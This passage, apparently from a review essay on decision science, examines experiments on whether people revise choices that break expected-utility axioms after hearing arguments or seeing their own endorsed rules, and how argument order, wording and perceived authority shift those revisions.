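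Herweg and colleagues review studies in which people face the same lotteries over several rounds, or get a chance to revise their choices, without anyone explaining an axiom to them. Overall, their choices tend to become more consistent with expected utility theory, so some of the 32 violators who moved to compliance would probably have done so anyway.

The direction in which the compliers changed their answers partly makes up for the lack of a control group. If they had only been careless the second time, their new violations should have split between SR′ and RS′ about as evenly as the original ones did. Instead, 31 switched to SR′ and two to RS′. If carelessness produces the two patterns equally often, it accounts for about four of the 33 changes, and Allais's argument accounts for the other 29. This estimate is rough, because the argument may also have attracted people who would otherwise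 have switched to RS′.

No similar check exists for the violators, since carelessness and persuasion could both have led them to compliance. If half of the 32 would have moved without an argument, and four compliers would have drifted away without one, the calculation becomes:

- **Argument to violators only:** (87 − 4 + 32)/147 = 78% compliance.
- **Argument to compliers only:** (54 + 16)/147 = 48% compliance.

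The remaining 30-point gap would disappear if people who heard nothing changed their answers as often as people who heard an argument, but the 31 to 2 split makes this very unlikely for the compliers. The exact endpoints of 37% and 81% deserve little weight, but the choice of who hears an argument probably had a large effect.

### Persuasion or obedience

Even if the arguments caused most of the changes, they may not have persuaded anyone. A person can switch because an economist seems to recommend it. Paying people based on their choices gives some protection against this, but not much here. Apart from the fee for taking part, people earned €8.05 on average, and only one of their 32 choices counted toward that amount. Each choice was worth about 25 cents in expectation, so a person who hardly cared which lottery they got gave up almost nothing by pleasing the experimenter.

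Humphrey and Kruse give two reasons for thinking that demand effects do not explain their results. One is that people followed Savage's argument more often than Allais's. Savage's argument led 53% of those who saw it to comply, while Allais's led 36% to answer SR′, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Humphrey and Kruse argue that the content of the argument should have made no difference if people were switching only to conform.

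This reasoning shows at most that obedience was not the whole explanation. If 30% of people in both groups would follow any argument at all, the remaining 6 points among the compliers and 23 points among the violators could be genuine persuasion. The rates would then differ as they did, even though most of the compliers' changes were obedience.

The comparison is also weak because people's first answers determined which argument they saw. Violators may have been less sure of their choices, or more willing to take advice, than compliers. The violators also included everyone who started with RS′, at least 59% of whom switched to compliance. Without that group, the comparison is between 36% for Allais's argument and at most 48% for Savage's. With groups of this size, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

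The other reason comes from Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis, which describes an experiment with two treatments. In one, people saw a single argument against their own first choices, as in the main experiment. In the other, everyone saw both arguments. People were about equally likely to switch in the two treatments. Humphrey and Kruse infer that people shown a single argument do not simply follow it.

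This is better evidence because the experimenter decided what people saw, rather than letting it depend on their first answers. Somebody who sees both arguments can't easily tell which answer the experimenter wants. If people had been obeying the single argument, adding a counterargument should have reduced switching. But both treatments asked people to reconsider their choices in light of what experts think, which may suggest that they ought to change something, and the comparison would miss that shared pressure. It could also have missed a real difference between the treatments, especially in a small sample.

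Kruse's result could also mean that people pay little attention to the arguments. If they switch equally often whether or not they see a defence of their original choice, they may be switching because they were asked again. A treatment with no argument would help to settle this, and would also help to interpret the 37% and 81% figures. In the main experiment, the compliers' strong movement toward SR′ suggests that they took in what Allais's argument recommended, but it doesn't show whether they agreed with it.

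A fair procedure might give everyone both arguments, so that an adviser could not choose who hears what. Judging by Kruse's experiment, though, this would not make people's answers any more stable than a single opposing argument does.

### Evidence from other problems

The 2024 experiment used only one set of prizes and probabilities, and the Allais paradox is sensitive to both. Humphrey and Kruse extended the work in *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes* (2025). The plural in the title refers to another problem that Allais devised, known as the common ratio effect, for which they had planned a follow-up study. In this problem the experimenter scales down the chances of winning in both options by the same factor. With Savage's prizes, one such pair would be:

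- **First problem:** $500,000 for certain, or a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million.
- **Second problem:** an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Multiplying both chances in the first problem by 0.11 gives the second problem, the choice between S′ and R′. Expected utility theory again requires the same choice in both. But many people take the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second.

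The later study supports the earlier one's main finding. Herweg and colleagues report that people often kept to choices that violated the axiom after hearing the case against them. Bayle and colleagues describe the two studies together as high-powered work that replicates and extends Slovic and Tversky's finding. This makes it less likely that the persistence was due to one particular pair of lotteries. Experiments that first ask people whether they endorse the axiom have sometimes found different results.

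Humphrey and Meickmann (2022) applied the method to the stationarity principle and obtained results like those for the sure-thing principle. Stationarity requires that delaying two rewards by the same amount not change which one a person prefers. Experience, like argument, may move people either toward standard theory or away from it. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that experience in experimental markets removed some violations of the theory and introduced others, depending on the type of market.

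### Rejecting the axiom and adopting the last argument heard

Humphrey and Kruse conclude from their data that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to violate the sure-thing principle. The 50 people who ended up at SR′ support this less than they seem to, because 31 of them had just read Allais's argument and had not been shown Savage's. Their choices show that SR′ appeals to people who hear the case for it, but not that people reject the axiom after considering both sides.

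The better evidence of rejection comes from the 17 people, or 12% of the sample, who answered SR′, read the case against it, and answered SR′ again. Even some of them may not have followed the argument, a problem Gilboa had noticed with his own test of rationality. The opposite pattern, RS′, gives some idea of how common this was, because nobody defends it. Of the 60 violators who read Savage's argument, 19 finished with SR′ and nine with RS′. If confusion and carelessness produce both patterns equally often, they could account for about nine of the 19 SR′ answers, leaving around ten. If the two patterns were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance roughly one time in eleven.

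So the experiment supports the claim that some people do not accept the axiom, but the total of 50 makes the evidence that there are many such people look stronger than it is. Slovic and Tversky's result and the 2025 study strengthen the case. Better evidence would include people's reasons. Mongin describes experiments that a group of Allais's followers designed in the 1970s to elicit such reasons, and he recommends reviving the approach. Researchers would first use people's reflective judgements to identify those who reason well, and then see which rules of choice those people endorse. Among the 17, this could distinguish someone who values certainty, as Allais did, from someone who did not read the text.

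The psychologist Jonathan Baron has argued that philosophical debate alone, and not such evidence, should determine standards of rationality, because standards based on what people accept could not be used to identify their biases. On his view, widespread rejection of the sure-thing principle would not be an objection to it.

How much the arguments influenced people does not depend on who is right about the axiom. Of the 147 people, 63 (43%) moved to the position their argument recommended, 32 to compliance and 31 to SR′. Another 71 (48%) kept to compliance or to SR′ after reading the case against it. Some of the 63 would have changed anyway, so 43% overstates the arguments' effect. But for a large minority, the final answer seems to have depended on which argument they happened to read.

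Humphrey and Kruse's analysis of individual changes counts choosing both safer options (SS′) and choosing both riskier ones (RR′) as the same outcome. It therefore doesn't show which pair each of the 32 violators who came to comply chose, and a preference learner would need to know that.

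## What people do when shown that they broke a rule they endorsed

Humphrey and Kruse's participants read arguments attributed to economists, and some may have switched out of respect for experts. An experimenter can reduce this problem by first asking people which rules they want their choices to follow and showing them where they broke those rules, so that the conflict is between two of their own judgements. Recent experiments of this kind have produced conflicting evidence about whether most violations are mistakes, partly because the researchers ran the reflection differently and partly because they counted the results differently.

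### Adopting rules before making choices

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a three-stage laboratory experiment with 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw 18 rules and decided whether they wanted each one to make a choice for them. Coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose black over grey and grey over white would receive black in a choice between black and white. If a dice roll selected this rule for payment, the rule made the choice for people who had adopted it, and everyone else chose for themselves. Six rules were axioms, and six "control" rules reversed them, so that the person in the example would receive white. The last six connected unrelated lotteries and made the opposing pairs harder to notice.

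In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, based on problems that had produced violations in earlier studies. In the third, they saw each rule they had adopted next to any choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. The instructions said that they did not have to make their rules and choices agree.

On average, about 85% of participants adopted each axiom and about 10% adopted each control rule. Adopting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had adopted one broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

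### What happened to the 468 violations

Participants broke axioms they had adopted 468 times. The online appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes* lists the outcomes question by question, which gives these totals:

| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Choices revised to fit | Axiom dropped | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | An option picked from three is still picked when one of the others is removed | 63 | 49 | 1 | 13 |
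| Dominance | An option with at least as good a chance of reaching every amount is picked | 194 | 56 | 41 | 97 |
| Transitivity | Choices do not form a cycle | 41 | 27 | 2 | 12 |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third lottery does not change the choice | 96 | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| Branch independence | Replacing a shared outcome with another shared outcome does not change the choice | 22 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
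| Consistency | The same question gets the same answer | 52 | 41 | 0 | 11 |
| All | | 468 | 218 | 59 | 191 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's headline result is that when people resolved a violation, they changed their choices to fit the axiom about 79% of the time (218 of 277). This figure excludes the 191 violations that people did not resolve. Across all 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the violation unresolved in 41%. In 175 of the 191 unresolved cases, they changed nothing.

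A second version of the experiment shows how misleading the headline figure can be. Participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, so dropping a rule could cost them money. There were again 468 violations. People revised their choices to fit the axiom in 209 cases, dropped the axiom in 20, and left 239 unresolved. The share of resolved cases that favoured the axiom rose to 91%, even though fewer violations ended in agreement with it than in the first version.

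Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that many people left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In the $1 version, participants left 33% of conflicts as they were the first time they could revise choices for an axiom, but 65% the last time. In the main version, the share rose from 31% to 40%, which could be chance.

People may also have failed to follow the explanation. One of the dominance questions offered these lotteries:

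- **A:** 10% chance of $1.25, 5% chance of $9, 85% chance of $9.75.
- **B:** 5% chance of $1.25, 5% chance of $1.50, 90% chance of $9.75.

Lottery B dominates A because it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and even Allais required rational people to respect dominance. But someone comparing the lotteries line by line sees $9 in A against $1.50 in B on the middle line and may pick A. Fifty-nine people who had adopted the dominance rule picked A, and 27 of them changed nothing after seeing the conflict. It is hard to believe that all 27 had a considered preference for the worse lottery.

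People left half of their independence violations unresolved, the same share as for dominance, and they revised their choices slightly more often than they did for dominance (34% against 29%). If confusion explains why dominance violations persisted, it could also explain why independence violations did. The independence question closest to Allais's work was a common ratio problem. People chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Of the 37 people who broke the axiom here after adopting it, 11 revised their choices to fit, four dropped the axiom and 22 did neither. This is weak support for calling the Allais pattern either a mistake or intentional.

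### Differences between axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked four questions about dominance and one about branch independence, so dominance accounts for 41% of all violations. If each axiom counted equally, the share of violations in which people revised their choices to fit the axiom would be 57% instead of 47%.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data with this problem in mind, and also accounted for the fact that many of the violations came from the same people. They compared how often people corrected violations of an axiom with how often they corrected violations of its control rule. Across all the axioms together, people still corrected axiom violations more often. But when the researchers tested each axiom separately, they found this effect only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

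Some of the missing effects are better supported than others. People corrected 79% of their consistency violations, the highest rate for any axiom, but only 5% of participants had adopted the control rule for consistency. They broke it just seven times, so there was almost nothing to compare that rate with. There is more data for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested in a separate online experiment with 500 people. Participants broke the axiom 471 times after adopting it and broke its control rule 216 times, and they revised their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases for both.

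Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. The data do not establish this, because people in the online experiment dropped independence after only 24% of their violations and left most of the rest unresolved. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that axioms involving mixtures of lotteries are harder to understand, so that people cannot tell when they have broken them. If so, clearer explanations would lead people to correct more of their violations, but would not if people had understood the axiom and rejected it.

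The online experiment also tested cognitive reflection with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their lotteries to fit independence after 36% of violations and dropped the axiom after 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their lotteries after 27% and dropped the axiom after 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that people who side with the axiom have generally thought hardest about it.

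### What the control rules can rule out

People might adopt a rule because they think the experimenter approves of it, because they want to avoid making another choice, or because they like following rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the control rules to check for these motives. The control rules had the same format and payment scheme as the axioms, so people with these motives should have adopted both. The gap between 85% adoption for the axioms and 10% for the control rules suggests that most people were responding to the content of the rules.

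When people had broken an axiom they endorsed, they changed their choices to fit it 47% of the time, compared with 20% for a control rule. Part of this difference could arise because people who adopt an unappealing rule may be unusual, but it remains among those who adopted both an axiom and its opposite. They revised toward the axiom in 40% of violations and toward the control rule in 19%. Nielsen and Rehbeck add that participants who see a rule they chose themselves are in effect taking their own advice, which should put less pressure on them than a lecture from an expert.

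Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) argue in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that this defence is incomplete. A simple abstract rule can be seductive, while the reasons for breaking it, such as regret, become clear only in particular choices. The control rules are just bad rules and do not supply those reasons, because seeing that one rule is bad gives people no reason to doubt its opposite. Herweg and colleagues add that the bad rules may have made the axioms look better by contrast.

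These objections seem right. Control rules can identify people who agree with everything, but not people who have worked out which rules a researcher would consider sensible. The instructions may even have helped participants work this out. To explain mixtures, the instructions described a special case of independence, in which someone who prefers black to grey also prefers a mixture of black and grey to grey alone, and commented that "many people would find this to be a desirable rule". Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that the 85% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the control rules were deliberately unappealing.

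In their replication, Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 people online and tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of these participants, 78% adopted the axiom and 51% adopted its control rule, which gives the opposite instruction, so at least 29% must have adopted both. Without the control rule, the 78% would have looked like much stronger support for the axiom than it was.

In the replication, people still corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its control rule (21% versus 7% on average). In the original laboratory data, the rates were 71% and 17%. Less attentive online participants may explain some of the decline, but Bayle and colleagues had also changed most of the lotteries.

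### Reconsidering choices without a stated rule

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, without ever stating an axiom to them. Each outcome was an amount to spend each year from age 65. All the choices came from a single decision tree. At 35, an investor picked a safe plan or a risky one, and the risky plan led by chance to one of two further choices at 50. The researchers presented parts of this tree in seven ways. For instance, they sometimes showed a plan as two gambles in sequence and sometimes as one gamble with the same overall probabilities.

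Because independence is hard to explain, Benjamin and colleagues broke it into six simpler requirements. Under each requirement, a person should make the same choice in two of the presentations. When a student's two choices differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. The student could then change either answer, reverse both, or keep both.

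Students revised inconsistent pairs toward consistency 46% of the time. When Benjamin and colleagues asked about pairs that were already consistent, students changed them only 1.9% of the time. Being asked again therefore cannot by itself explain the revisions, as it might in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment. But the screens for inconsistent pairs told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this wording hinted at an error.

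Two to four weeks later, 237 of the original students came back for a second session. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and their cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

The one exception was a requirement called Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices, which students violated in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. A student violated it by choosing differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe plan. This resembles Bradley and Stefánsson's suggestion that winning nothing may be worse for someone who gave up a certain prize. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple model in which giving up the safe plan makes people more willing to take risks, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Some people may care about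 what they turned down, but it does not seem to affect them all in the same way.

When students revised a choice, the researchers asked them why. Students selected "I made a mistake when I first chose" in 45.7% of cases and "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" in 38.4%. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for the axioms because, they argue, deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, the second answer describes preference shaping. Students had to pick from a short list of reasons, so their answers may not distinguish a new preference from a better understanding of an old one. Still, counting all these revisions as corrected mistakes goes beyond what students reported in more than a third of cases.

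If students were discovering stable preferences, their revised choices should agree across the two sessions more often than their initial ones. They did, but only slightly, with agreement rising from 68.1% for initial choices to 72.2% for revised ones. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, so more than a fifth of their final choices still differed. The revisions also did not carry over well to new choices. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, was back at 0.8 when the second began, and then fell to 0.2.

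This experiment also gives some information about which way people revised their choices, which a preference learner needs and which is mostly missing from the other experiments. When one investment was clearly riskier, students moved slightly toward it as they reconsidered. But when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that included risk aversion and random errors, they found fewer errors and no systematic change in risk aversion. In the model, students had been tolerant of risk all along, and their early errors had made them look more cautious. A learner that only counted risky choices would therefore infer that reflection had made the students bolder, even if their preferences had stayed the same, as this model implies.

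### Changing the procedure

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure favoured the axioms. They ran a modified version at the University of Bonn, with 237 people in the main analysis, and made four changes to how people judged the rules and revised their choices:

- They left out the control rules.
- They called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule".
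- They showed people all their choices related to an axiom together, instead of one violation at a time.
- They let everyone revise, including people who had not endorsed the axiom or had not broken it.

They also chose lotteries that might give people a reason to break an axiom, and displayed what both options would pay for each number the computer might draw. In one problem, the option favoured by the dominance axiom paid nothing on 38 of 100 numbers, €9 on 42 and €30 on 20. The other paid nothing on 42 numbers, €9 on 38 and €30 on 20. But on 20 of the numbers, the favoured option paid nothing while the other paid €30, and someone might reject the favoured option to avoid regretting their choice if one of those numbers came up.

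Endorsement averaged 61%, with 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. The two least endorsed rules are directly relevant to Savage's ticket table. Branch independence is close to the sure-thing principle itself. Consistency was defined more broadly than in the earlier experiment, since it required that moving prizes to different tickets should not affect a choice if the probabilities stay the same. Savage's argument assumes this, as Hagen's objection showed, yet only about half of the participants endorsed it.

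Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up neither endorsing nor following it. They treated each person's behaviour on each axiom as one case. Of the 240 cases that clearly fit one of these definitions, about 70% were intentional.

Like the 79% in the earlier study, this figure excludes unclear cases. Of all cases with a violation at any stage, 43% were intentional, 19% were mistakes and 38% were neither. The two studies also treat inaction differently. Herweg and colleagues count someone who never endorsed an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing as an intentional violator, but they count a violation as a mistake only if the person changes something. Only 29% of the intentional cases involved a change of mind about the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had all adopted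 the axiom they broke, so if they changed nothing, the violation counted as unresolved and was excluded from the headline figure.

Herweg and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The table compares the results with the share of resolved violations in the earlier experiment that ended with the person dropping the axiom:

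| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck: axiom dropped | Herweg and colleagues, initial endorsers: intentional | Herweg and colleagues, everyone: intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

For each axiom, restricting the sample to people who had initially endorsed it reduced the share of violations that were intentional by about 30 percentage points, even though nobody's answers had changed. In this group, mistakes clearly outnumbered intentional violations for dominance, but neither kind was significantly more common for the other three axioms.

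The experiments still differ after this adjustment, but not always in the same direction. Herweg and colleagues' endorsers were more likely than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants to reject transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but less likely to reject dominance. A procedure that simply made axioms look less attractive should have increased rejection of all four. The two experiments used very different lotteries to test dominance, which probably explains part of the difference.

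### The test with the original display

Herweg and colleagues also tested whether their results were due to the way they displayed the lotteries. They gave 112 more people the same problems in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists only prizes and probabilities and so does not show when an option might lead to regret.

The display strongly affected some of the initial choices. Nobody violated dominance in the plain format, compared with 52% of people in the main experiment. But the display had little effect on how people dealt with the remaining violations. The share of clear violations that were intentional was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, similar to the main results. The new display therefore does not explain why Herweg and colleagues found so many intentional violations.

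The consistency result also raises doubt about the word "intentional". The two choices that tested consistency were identical without the information about which numbers carried which prizes. People counted as intentional violators if they answered the two differently, saw this, kept their answers and declined to endorse the axiom. Some may have wanted variety, but others may have been indifferent or had no preference between the lotteries, and so had nothing to correct.

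### Comparing the designs

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | Benjamin and colleagues | Herweg and colleagues | Bayle and colleagues, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 110, mostly Ohio State students | 596 Cornell students, 237 of them twice | 237 in Bonn, plus 112 with the plain display | 451 US adults online |
| **Axioms** | Six, including independence | Transitivity and six parts of independence | Four, without independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
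| **What people compared with their choices** | A rule they had adopted | Their answer to the same choice in another form | A "choice assistant", endorsed or not | A rule they had adopted |
| **Control rules** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Who could revise** | People who broke a rule they had adopted | People with inconsistent answers, plus some consistent pairs as a check | Everyone | People who broke a rule they had adopted |
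| **Stakes** | Real, up to $30 | Hypothetical | Real, up to €60 | Real, about £2 on average |
| **Endorsement of axioms** | 85% | Not asked | 61% | 78% |
| **Main result** | 47% of violations revised to fit, 13% led to dropping the axiom | Inconsistencies fell from 22% to 8% | 70% of clear violations intentional | 21% of violations corrected, against 7% for the control rule |

The drop in endorsement from 85% to 61% is what one would expect if procedure-dependence is high, but it can't be attributed to leaving out the bad rules and using a more modest name. Although both changes could make people less inclined to endorse an axiom, the experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate their effect. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants judged a simpler version of consistency, and Herweg and colleagues explained the axioms with more precise diagrams and examples about ice cream. The participants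 also came from different countries. Endorsement dropped less for the two axioms whose content was most similar across the experiments, from 83% to 68% for transitivity and from 90% to 83% for dominance.

The revisions are harder still to compare. Herweg and colleagues simultaneously changed the lotteries, the grouping of the choices, the wording and who could revise. In additional tests that isolated two of the differences, counting only people who initially endorsed a rule changed the conclusion substantially, while the display had little effect on the revisions. No experiment has yet isolated how much the control rules, the name "choice assistant" or the grouped revisions affect what people decide.

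## How order, wording and authority change the outcome

Psychologists have separately varied the order of arguments, the wording of options and what the experimenter seemed to want, though mostly with problems other than Allais's. Some of these changes had almost no effect, while others shifted choices by about 50 percentage points.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain how people value things. According to the theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, such as why they should keep an object and why they should sell it, and recall reasons for each. The first reasons make opposing ones harder to recall. People therefore think of more reasons for the side they consider first, and their valuation shifts toward that side.

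One experiment used coffee mugs. People who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much money to sell it as non-owners would give up to get one. Owners tended to think first of reasons to value the mug, and non-owners of reasons to prefer the money. Changing the order in which people were asked for these reasons eliminated the difference in price.

Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, applied the theory to a choice about risk. Participants read about a disease that would kill 720 people unless the government acted, and chose between two programmes. One would save 240 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. This is a standard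 way to produce a framing effect, in which people choose differently when only the description of the options changes. In the first study, 71% of those who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 55% of those who read about deaths. Those who read about lives saved also thought of more arguments for the certain programme.

In the second study, 534 people had to write arguments for one programme and then for the other before choosing. Some wrote them in the order that their version of the text tends to prompt, and others in the reverse order. The published estimates imply that the gap in choices between the two versions was about 40 percentage points in the usual order and about 17 in the reverse order. They also imply that writing the arguments for the certain programme first raised the share of people who chose it by about 12 points on average. A later study with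 576 people, which called the disease Ebola and added photographs, gave nearly the same result.

Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined results from 27 papers. Changing the order of the questions reduced the average framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations, so order seems to account for much of the effect but not all of it. Johnson and Elke Weber helped develop the theory and co-authored both the meta-analysis and the disease studies, so confirmation from other researchers would be valuable.

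The 12-point figure is the most relevant one for an adviser, because it indicates how much someone could gain by controlling the order of the arguments without leaving any out. The gap in Humphrey and Kruse's data between giving arguments only to violators and giving them only to compliers is much larger. The 12-point figure may also overstate the effect of order on people who read the arguments, because participants in the disease studies wrote their own, which probably engages memory more than reading Savage's and Allais's cases in either order.

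### Which example comes first

Reflection can also move from particular cases to a general rule, and the order of the cases may then matter. Moral philosophers often work this way with the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into the boxcar's path. These might differ because, according to the Doctrine of Double Effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

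Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which moral scenarios were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers later endorsed. Of those who saw the trolley case Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

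Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to make the effect go away. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one harsher case on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The harsher case was either Push or a version called Drop, where a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

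Switch was rated 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a harsher case. Ratings of Push hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 45% of people rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, but only 24% did so when Switch came first. Putting Push first made people's answers more uniform mainly by changing their view of Switch, which they judged less firmly. If the Allais problems work similarly, an adviser could influence whether a person ends up at SS′ or RR′ by opening with the problem that person feels most strongly about.

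Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other people, even those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or said they had a stable opinion about it. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated the cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the harsher case came first, compared with 42% to 52% for the other philosophers. The larger shift among specialists could be chance. A minute or two is very little time for philosophical reflection, so longer study might still help.

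The effect on principles did not replicate. In the second experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing a harsher case first. The margin of error excludes the 16-point difference found in 2012. But in this experiment, other questions came between the cases and the principles, and too few participants faced conditions like the original ones for a direct comparison.

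The choice of cases did affect one principle. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% judged it morally better to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. The choice of cases may therefore influence general principles even when their order doesn't. Judgements about particular cases are clearly less stable than general principles, and a preference learner would usually collect judgements about cases.

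### What a choice of words tells the listener

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants a disease problem of the same kind. Of the philosophers who saw it first, 32% chose the risky programme when the text described how many people each option would save, and 79% when it described how many would die. Many decision theorists regard this difference as plainly irrational, because the two texts describe the same outcomes.

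McKenzie and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable to respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions, because the speaker's choice between them may reveal something about the speaker. They call this information leakage. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment may be comparing it with treatments that fewer patients survive, while one who says that 15% die may have better treatments in mind. A patient who feels more positive after hearing the survival rate is therefore responding to a real clue about how the treatment compares with others.

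The explanation requires speakers to choose their words systematically and listeners to notice, and experiments have found both. When participants had to describe a research team's record to a manager, those who had read that the team was excellent were more likely to report its successes than those who had read that it was poor. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one, then had to place either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup at the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full.

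A study of basketball ratings tested whether inferences about what is typical are enough to produce a framing effect. One group rated a player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and gave higher ratings when the description said "made 40%". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made 40%" tended to give lower estimates. Each member of a third group then received one of these estimates, along with a description of the player that gave both percentages. The third group's ratings differed in the same way as the first group's, although everyone in it had read the same description. Participants who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to infer what is typical, showed a much smaller effect.

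If information leakage explains a revised choice, the person may have changed their beliefs about the options or about the adviser's opinion, while their tastes stayed the same. A learner that treats the new answer as a fact about tastes would then attribute the adviser's opinion to the person. However, McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established information leakage as an explanation for risky choices, where the wording usually covers both options and so doesn't obviously recommend either.

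### Arguments about whether wording should matter

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky believed that people want to give the same answer however a problem is worded, and are puzzled to find that they haven't. They supported this with anecdotes but no data. The psychologist Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown a framing effect in the disease problem whether the two versions called for the same answer. In one experiment 69% agreed that they did, and in another 47% agreed.

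McKenzie and colleagues went further and gave people arguments, in three experiments that they describe in outline ahead of a full report:

- **A medical treatment.** A doctor can describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Participants judged whether a patient should let the doctor's choice of words influence them. Before answering, they read an argument that the wording is irrelevant, an argument that it reveals the doctor's attitude, both arguments, or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced, and the arguments made no significant difference.
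- **Ground beef.** Participants rated beef described as "85% lean" and then as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% changed an answer. After they had read arguments on both sides, only another 2% did.
- **The disease problem.** About 20% of participants chose differently in the two versions. Arguments for and against doing so left their opinions almost unchanged. This result covers only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test.

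In the beef experiment, people also rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale. After the arguments, the average rose from 3.3 to 4.4 among those who had given consistent ratings, but only from 6.4 to 6.6 among those who had not. The arguments therefore shifted opinions somewhat, away from the standard view of rationality.

These results seem to conflict with Humphrey and Kruse's, where 43% of participants moved to the position that an argument recommended. But in the beef and disease experiments everyone read both sides, so two persuasive arguments could have cancelled out. Only the medical experiment tested one argument at a time, and its participants judged what a hypothetical patient should do, so they had no earlier choice of their own to revise. The experiments show that people don't generally accept the standard principle once they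 understand it, but are weaker evidence that a one-sided adviser would have no influence.

### A display that helps only while people can see it

Savage changed his mind in front of a ticket table. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, tested whether people who have learned to use such a table still benefit from it after it disappears. They used stochastic dominance, the same requirement that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often broke and that even Allais accepted. A typical problem offers these lotteries:

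- **Better lottery:** 5% chance of £12, 5% chance of £14, 90% chance of £96.
- **Worse lottery:** 10% chance of £12, 5% chance of £90, 85% chance of £96.

Many people prefer the worse lottery, perhaps because it seems to have two large prizes and only one small one. Writing the prizes on 20 tickets makes the comparison easy:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Tickets 4–20 |
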